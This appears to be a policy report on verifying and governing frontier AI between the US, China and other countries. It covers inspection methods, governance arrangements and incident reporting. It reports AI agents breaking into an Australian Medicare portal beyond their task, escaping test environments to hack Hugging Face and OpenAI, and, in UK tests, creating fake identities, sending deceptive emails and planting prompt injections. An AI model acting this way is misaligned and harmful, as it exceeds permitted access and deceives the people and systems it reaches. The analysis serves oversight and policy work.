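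Network taps copy the data that passes between chips or in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures this traffic as raw evidence of what the cluster did. Inspectors would still have to work out whether that was allowed. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit taps to existing chips, but they say that confirming from the traffic that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared is an unsolved problem. The traffic can also contain a company's most valuable secrets, so both governments would have to examine the taps before installing them.

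### Records, reruns and devices inside chips

Inspectors can also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it:

1. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version and of the data used.
2. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the saved versions.

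Inspectors do not need to repeat much of the run. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and a rerun always exposed a false one, rerunning 60 random intervals would catch the developer about 95% of the time. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors must accept small mismatches, and a skilled forger might hide changes within that margin. Reruns also cannot reveal a training run that the developer never declared.

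Chips could instead keep their own records, count their operations or refuse to work without a licence. This could give inspectors the most detailed view, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no working prototype of a chip that meters its own computing. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to reach data centres. On that estimate, the whole process would take about five and a half to eight years.

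China would also have to trust a meter inside an American-designed chip. If the chip had a remote off switch, whoever controlled the switch could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

People can do some of this work while the technology is still in development. Inspectors could watch the gates of a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible in under two years. But an inspector cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. The 2025 draft treaty therefore calls for switching off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, with continued checks that they stay off.

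Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work the methods closest to ready. These methods are more likely to expose a 145,000-chip training run, which involves many people who might talk, than fine-tuning, which a few loyal employees could do in secret. Potential whistleblowers need protection from their own government, which may be the one breaking the agreement.

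Insiders matter most for checking incident reports, because no sensor in a data centre can show that an official passed on a warning. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese port, Beijing might detect the break-in itself and compare its date with that of Washington's message. If Beijing detected nothing and received no message, it could not tell whether no incident had occurred, the developer had kept one from Washington, or Washington had kept one from Beijing. Staff testimony and sealed logs could later show which was true, but too late to protect the port.

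### Testing a model without taking its weights

No developer would send its best model's weights to a rival government. The rival's testers would not want to reveal their questions either, because a test of cyberattack skills can also help train a model in those skills, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns. One solution is a small computing centre that both sides have inspected and neither controls alone. A test there might run as follows:

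1. The developer loads the weights and the testers load their questions, both encrypted.
2. The centre runs the test with no outside connection.
3. Only the agreed result leaves the building, such as a score or whether the model passed a threshold.
4. Both sides watch the centre erase its memory.

Someone might have tampered with the hardware, or a detailed result might leak part of a secret. Serious cyber tests take many hours and need a simulated network, which the centre would have to hold along with the test questions. The simplest way to cheat would be to load a weaker model than the one the company intends to release.

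Cryptography could prevent that substitution. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. It can then attach a proof to any answer showing that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. If the proofs for answers in the secure test and for answers given to the public match the same fingerprint, the same model produced both.

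Anthropic tried FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU could prove about 110 tokens a second and that checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

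Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of which model produced an answer could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing the answer normally, so a developer could not afford to prove every answer. Inspectors could instead pick one answer in a thousand to be proved, after the developer had committed itself to all of them. This would add roughly 7% to 10% to the developer's computing bill. The model's fingerprint covers only its weights, so inspectors would need another way to confirm that any separate filters around the model were still switched on.

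### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much governments could verify now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Baker and colleagues, who are more cautious, describe six largely independent methods that could each provide meaningful evidence. They expect that a determined state could evade the ones that rely on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The two assessments are compatible if governments begin with claims that people and existing equipment can check.

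Checks on exported chips could come soonest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects methods that governments could introduce within about a year under existing laws. These methods would help track chips but give little information about what a chip does after it arrives.

Engineers have also begun to test monitoring equipment in small installations. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat that equipment and publishes the failures as well as the successes. A rack holds at most dozens of chips, so these pilots are thousands of times smaller than the example run.

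Support for this work is growing. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on how outsiders can gather evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights. In July leading figures from the major developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. IFP wants CAISI to lead a verification consortium with industry that would coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. CAISI would need a much larger budget to do this well.

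### Rival inspectors or a neutral body

A neutral body could inspect all the rivals, or they could inspect each other. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) finds both models in nuclear history and complains that AI specialists often conflate them. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In arms control, states check each other's compliance with agreed limits, either through very intrusive visits or from a distance.

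Inspections could expose secrets whether the two powers check each other or a neutral body checks both. American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres would have good reason to look for more than violations. A neutral body would have less reason to spy, but its staff would come from many countries, and a single leak could give both powers' secrets to others. In either case, keeping the model weights encrypted and letting inspectors see only an agreed result would help.

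The United States and China have more of the expertise needed to check each other's claims than a neutral body would. They have most of the engineers who have built frontier models and would know how someone might disguise a training run. A neutral body would have to recruit such engineers and pay them enough to leave industry. Britain has done this at UK AISI, but China is unlikely to consider that institute neutral.

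A rival government has the strongest motive to find cheating, but it also has a motive to exaggerate what it finds, and other countries might not believe an accusation based on secret intelligence. They would be more likely to accept a neutral inspector's finding if they believed the inspector could resist pressure from Washington and Beijing.

The same equipment can serve both a US-China arrangement and a global one. American and Chinese engineers could design a sensor together, choose units at random from a large batch, take some apart to look for tampering and install the rest. A neutral body could then keep the sealed records and open them only if one side complained. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for mutually trusted research of this kind, and IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Neither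 government has announced such a project.

### Whether imperfect checks are enough

Sceptics can accept this research and still doubt that a treaty would work. As developers find more efficient methods, they need fewer chips to reach a given ability, so a violation that takes 100,000 chips today may later take few enough to fit in a building that satellites cannot identify. Confirming that everyone had kept to an outdated limit would create false confidence. Inspectors also could not do anything about open weights that people had already downloaded.

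Politics may be an even greater obstacle, since a government that refuses to admit inspectors will not change its mind just because they have better sensors. Asia Society expects mutual suspicion over intent, access and verification to make any US–China safety talks fragile. Panda thinks politics did more than technology to limit nuclear verification and expects the same for AI.

Inspectors may not have to catch every violation, because a state will hesitate to cheat if it is likely to be caught. Several weak methods can together make detection likely. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. This works only if the methods fail for different reasons. A well-hidden site could escape detection by satellites, electricity records and inspectors alike, so insiders and intelligence agencies would remain important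 even with excellent technology.

Panda also argues that some verification is better than leaving governments to assume the worst. Uncertainty about what a rival can do encourages governments to race, so even partial evidence that the rival is holding back could reduce the pressure. Lawfare also describes verification as possible but "not trivial".

Better verification tools would also make an agreement less disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because inspectors could not yet distinguish training from permitted work. Tools that could do so would let the data centres keep serving customers. Few governments would accept a shutdown of their AI industry, so this ability may affect the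 chances of an agreement more than the accuracy of any one sensor does.

Governments could also promise only what others can check, as the nuclear powers did in the 1963 test ban. For AI, they could begin with very large training runs and proof that a released model is the one that testers examined. The agreement would not cover secret fine-tuning, which could still make a model dangerous.

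## Two-power leadership and global coordination compared

Governments could agree on a few verifiable commitments and still disagree about who should make them. The table compares the nine main arrangements, as they stood in early December 2026, on the five questions from the first section.

| Arrangement | Access to models | Who sets the threshold | Power to compel | Who learns the result | Whom it binds |
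|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American review | Before release, if the developer agrees | Security agencies for cyberattack, in secret; developers for the rest | None under the June order or the accord; export law can force a withdrawal | The developer and federal agencies; the public mainly for Chinese models | No company by law; six have made pledges |
| China's filing system | Developers test their own services | TC260 for content; nobody for dangerous abilities | The CAC can refuse or suspend a service | Regulators | Services open to the public in mainland China |
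| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | Nobody yet | None | The two governments | Two states, politically |
| UK AISI | Before release, if the developer agrees | Developers | None | The developer and the British government; the public in part | Nobody |
| The Network | Mostly open-weight models | Nobody | None | Members, and the public for guidance | Ten members, voluntarily |
| Summit declarations and Paris Call | Left to developers | Developers | None | The public, for what companies choose to publish | Signatories, politically |
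| UN panel and dialogue | Open-weight models only | Nobody | None | All 193 UN members | Nobody |
| WAICO | None yet | Nobody | None | Undecided | Member states, once they ratify |
| EU AI Act | On demand, up to weights and source code | Lawmakers for who must test; developers for acceptable risk, subject to challenge | Fines, restriction, recall | The Commission, mostly in confidence | Any developer that sells in the EU |

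Only the EU has both the right to examine models and the power to act on what it finds. CAISI and UK AISI have experienced testers but lack the power to act on their findings, while the CAC has that power but few testers. Hiring testers for a regulator would probably be easier than giving a testing body legal powers, because developers might stop cooperating with a tester that could punish them.

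Arrangements with more members tend to have less power. The EU is an exception because it can regulate foreign developers without their governments' consent.

The biggest gap is the lack of agreed thresholds for how much of a dangerous ability is too much. Only the June order directs a government to set one, and it covers only cyberattack. Neither Washington and Beijing nor the wider groups have agreed on a level, so choosing between two-power leadership and global coordination would not fill this gap.

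### The break-in at an Australian government website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government sites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation.

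The agent had the ordinary task of researching medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

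These details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what, and when:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
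| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 96 |

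Albanese gave the date of the break-in as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 92 days to find the incident and about 29 more to report it. The government then took nine days to inform its own senior officials. A law requiring a report within two days of discovery would have saved about four weeks, but Australia would still not have known about the incident for almost two months. OpenAI found the break-in only because it searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July, the Medicare portal had been breached for five weeks and OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government.

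OpenAI said it waited to share its findings because it wanted to investigate and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). That was reasonable, but the portal's flaw remained while OpenAI investigated, and someone else could have found it. Tony Burke, the Australian minister for cyber security, says AI has cut the time it takes to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

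The company also decided which incidents to report. Its agents had accessed sites belonging to the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health as well. It judged that the case at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the agent's actions there "seemed consistent with public access". According to Information Age, the agent had been trying to get non-public data. Both accounts may be right, since the attempt failed, but a regulator that wanted to learn from near misses would probably have asked for a report on that case too.

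### Other incidents in 2026

Several other developers and testers had incidents that summer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had to complete a benchmark that measured their maximum cyber ability. They broke out of their environment and also hacked OpenAI itself. OpenAI confirmed its part five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website.

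In one case, a model attacked a real website without escaping its sandbox. In July, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI that a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The models had instructions to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real web address, and one of them attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. A rule that applied only to sandbox escapes might not cover this attack.

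Government testers can cause harm too. During the UK AISI tests, models created fake identities on GitHub, a platform for sharing software, and sent deceptive emails. They also planted prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to mislead other AI systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

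These problems have also appeared in a Chinese model. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. The United States and China would therefore both have incidents to report through a shared channel.

### Who had to warn Australia, and who could act

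None of the nine arrangements clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia, and no federal AI law required it to report the break-in to the US government. The European Commission has since questioned OpenAI, but any report due under EU law would have gone to EU authorities, not to Australia.

The US–China channel did not exist in June. In November, Bessent described its trigger as serious incidents involving a country's own models. If the channel had existed in June with that trigger, Washington might have had to tell Beijing that an American AI agent had entered an Australian system before anyone told Australia.

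Australia and the United States both belong to the Network, but its members compare testing methods and have no system for reporting incidents to each other. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes the break-in as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction. Albanese announced the break-in during the UN General Assembly, on the same day that the Security Council heard from AI developers about safeguards, but neither body could send investigators to OpenAI.

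Services Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI had the records of what the agent had tried and why, so the government depended on the company's offer to brief officials and supply evidence. Parliament could also ask questions, but OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

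Albanese said an inquiry would also examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Charges could be difficult to bring under ordinary hacking laws if prosecutors had to show that a person intended the break-in. Officials have therefore proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such an offence would generally punish a company for not taking enough care to stop the conduct, so prosecutors would not need to prove that it had ordered the agent to break in.

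OpenAI could act fastest. It blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. It also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Services Australia could repair the portal. The American government had the most power over OpenAI, but it had not suffered the break-in. The Australian government had the strongest reason to demand changes but much less power to impose them.

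### What Australia plans to do

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran with Australia's cyber agencies and AI Safety Institute, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious hacking better than an accident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

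On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large fines. Developers would have to report serious incidents quickly, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. The announcement goes further than the review, which only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, so the details could still become weaker.

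Australia faces the same problem as Britain, because it wants cooperation from companies that it also plans to regulate. PM&C recommends exchanging staff with frontier developers and encouraging them to do research and safety work in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage. If the companies opened local offices, a regulator would have people to question and assets from which to collect fines, but the companies could threaten to withdraw the jobs and investment.

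### Arguments for two-power leadership

Supporters of two-power leadership argue that an agreement between the United States and China could cover almost every major developer, since nearly all frontier models come from those two countries. Triolo, McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about how far such talks should go, but all four would begin with Washington and Beijing.

The Australian case supports this argument only in part. The American government could have put far more pressure on OpenAI than the Australian government. But a government also needs a reason to use its power, and American officials answer to American voters, who gain from OpenAI's success and did not suffer the break-in. A two-power arrangement would protect other countries only if Washington and Beijing chose to cover harm abroad in their oversight.

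Another argument is that two governments can deal with each other more easily than 193 can. In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend frequent meetings between the same technical officials from each side. These officials could learn each other's methods and speak frankly, which would be hard in a large assembly. But the task would involve more than the two governments, because each would have to secure compliance from several companies.

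The need for secrecy also favours a small group, since testers cannot safely tell every UN member about a new way to attack computer networks. But this argument supports cooperation among allies more than cooperation with China. By July Anthropic had let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

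The two powers also have leverage through their markets, chips and control over companies. Trump has written that his leadership and regulatory authority are enough protection against AI's dangers. But governments can also use this leverage to win the AI race. McGuire favours tighter export controls on China but wants them kept out of the safety talks, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Following this advice would make the talks less vulnerable to trade disputes, but negotiators would give up their strongest means of obtaining concessions.

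A less demanding version of two-power leadership would leave much of the work to companies. Before the September talks, the United States suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). OpenAI's conduct towards Australia is a fair test of this idea. The company searched its records and found a break-in that Australia might otherwise never have traced to OpenAI. It then waited four weeks before sending the warning to a public inbox. Companies may be the best at finding incidents, but someone else should set the deadline for reporting them and decide who receives the reports.

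### Arguments for global coordination

People outside the two powers argue that AI's harms cross borders, so the affected countries should have a say. António Guterres and Mia Mottley have made this case at the United Nations and in Barbados. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the June incident was completely unacceptable. In *Running amok*, David Wroe and Justin Bassi of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, argue that "responsible nations" should draw a line between powerful and dangerous AI, with frontier laboratories as indispensable partners.

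Australia can repair its websites and pass its own law without a world body, which opponents of such a body can cite as evidence that a country can protect itself alone. But Australia cannot as easily make an American company search its internal records, which held the only early evidence of the break-in, and a country cannot enforce its law over an incident it does not know about.

Legitimacy is harder to measure than access, but it affects compliance because governments are more likely to accept a test result or a limit if they helped write the rules. The Tsinghua scholars who support WAICO make a similar argument about representation for developing countries. A General Assembly vote does not give inspectors access to data centres, as critics point out. But a two-power agreement would also need other countries' help, for example to track chips in Singapore or Malaysia, and governments would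 have less reason to help if they had no part in writing it.

Another argument for global coordination is that if only the United States and China imposed strict rules, a developer could move some of its staff or training to a country with weaker ones. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, has a similar fear about Britain regulating alone. Relocation is slow today because frontier training needs large data centres and chips that exporting countries control. It will become easier if developers need less computing power for a given ability, so the argument is likely to grow stronger.

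Open-weight models are the hardest problem for both approaches. Almost all of China's models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American ones for their "geostrategic value", so a bargain between the two governments would probably not restrict them. People everywhere use these models, which is a reason to involve more countries, but a global body could not recall a downloaded model either. It could still share warnings, test results and defensive tools, which would help governments that have no testers.

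Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, concluded from the June incident that the country had to work closely with the companies that build the most advanced AI. For a government in this position, the choice between two-power leadership and global coordination may matter less than whether the company involved knows whom in that government to contact and has a duty to do so.

### Why one government might test only if the other does

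A small game shows why supporters of the two-power route disagree about how much an agreement could achieve. Suppose that two governments each decide whether to make their developers test new models and hold back dangerous ones. Testing delays a release but lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries. The numbers below are invented and show how good each result is for one government:

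| | The rival tests | The rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| This government tests | 4 | 1 |
| This government does not test | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both test. A government that tests alone does worst, because it loses time and still faces the danger from its rival's models. Let *p* be the probability that the rival tests. The expected results are:

- testing: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- not testing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

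Testing is worthwhile when 1 + 3*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means that *p* is at least 50%. In this version, talks and inspections can make testing the better choice, for example by raising a government's confidence in its rival from 40% to 60%.

Now suppose a government gains more from racing ahead while its rival is testing, so the 3 becomes a 5. Not testing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than testing. Even a government certain that its rival will test does better by not testing. The change happens when the payoff for racing ahead of a testing rival reaches 4, which is what each government gets when both test.

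Much of the disagreement about US–China talks concerns these numbers. Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies a value closer to 5 than to 3. Sheehan's case for parallel action implies that testing alone is worth more than the value in the table, because testing also protects a government from its own developers' models. If the 1 in the original table became 2.5, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

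Other countries could also change the result. If large markets refused untested models, and the lost sales cost a government's developers the equivalent of more than one point, testing would be the better choice for that government whatever the rival did, even in the version with the 5. The EU could impose part of that cost, and a group that included Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan could add to it. A developer that gives its weights away would be less affected, because it has fewer sales to lose.

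Unlike in the game, governments meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier, but they may also misjudge each other's values, which makes it harder. The table also has no payoffs for other countries, such as Australia, so the two governments could both be content with a result that left those countries exposed.

### How the number of parties affects compliance

If each party to an agreement is 80% likely to comply, independently of the others, the probability that all comply is 64% (0.8²) for two parties and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) for ten. Each of the ten would have to be about 96% likely to comply to match the two-party figure.

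This calculation favours a small agreement if a single violation, such as the release of one dangerous model's weights, could undo it. It matters much less for incident reports. If eight out of ten governments warn others promptly, the world is safer even though the other two do not.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Countries that share tests and inspectors may all comply because they expect the others to, or may all stop when one important member leaves. The relevant parties are also often companies. If Washington and Beijing each had to secure compliance from five developers, the agreement would again depend on ten parties. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all ten complied would be 11%. Having only two governments in the agreement therefore helps only if each can control its own developers, and the United States has no regular legal means of doing so.

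### Proposals led by middle powers

A middle power is a country with enough money, skill or market access to influence others but no AI developer that rivals the leading companies. Canada wants to help such countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, while Australia is focusing on rules and access. Wroe and Bassi's coalition of responsible nations could combine these efforts.

The simplest joint measure would be a common duty to report incidents. Members could agree on one form, one deadline and one list of contacts, then write the duty into their own laws. OpenAI would be unlikely to stay out of every member's market to avoid reporting, and one common rule would be cheaper to follow than ten different ones. The members would not need American or Chinese permission, though the American government might treat fines for failing to report as an attack on its companies.

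Such a group could learn more about break-ins within its members' borders but could not control the release of a frontier model. It would also have little influence over a Chinese developer that publishes weights and has no local office. Its best chance of wider influence would be to offer the two powers something they could adopt, such as a tested reporting system for their own channel.

### Starting with two powers and widening later

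MacCarthy and Schonander propose the opposite order. They think the US–China exchange could over time become a global institution modelled on what the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls trans-governmental networks. In these networks, specialist officials from different countries build lasting ties through frequent contact and regular meetings, without a central body having power over them. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the Network excludes China, and would keep WAICO and the proposed US-led coalition separate.

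They also insist that the wider body should remain strictly non-regulatory. This would make the body easier for Washington to accept, but it would not have given Australia the right it lacked in June to hear about the break-in. Nuclear and climate history suggests that late joiners get more from an agreement when they have time to change the text before it is final. If the two powers settle on definitions and reporting forms several years before inviting anyone else, other countries may find them hard to change.

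The two governments could widen the incident channel slightly from the start by promising to warn any country whose systems their developers' agents had entered, as well as each other. The warning would need to include only the affected address, the time and the flaw, so it would reveal little about the model. The two sides would not have to agree on a capability threshold or let in inspectors. Companies would still have to report incidents to their own government first.

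### What observers expected from the talks

Published predictions about a US–China agreement were cautious in 2026. On 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with red lines "exceeds what can be reasonably hoped for" in the next phase of talks. Ten weeks later, the two governments announced an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander had underestimated how soon the governments would adopt part of the idea, but they were right about the red lines, which the governments have not defined.

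Welch wrote on 23 September that expectations for AI at that week's summit "should be low", but that talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination in later years. The results fit the first part of his prediction fairly well, since the two sides announced a dialogue and a channel but no limits on either country's models. It is too early to judge the second part. Even official statements about the near future were unreliable. In a Reuters report of 7 September, a White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-month, but Bessent met He Lifeng on the 20th.

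None of these forecasts included a probability or a precise definition of success. A useful forecast would separate a working incident channel, a shared testing standard and a binding limit on models, because the first needs much less agreement than the last. Working incident channels and national laws will probably come before a binding global framework. Australia can pass its planned law in 2027 without any foreign government's consent, but Guterres's framework, due that November, would need the support of governments that still disagree about whether the United Nations should oversee AI.
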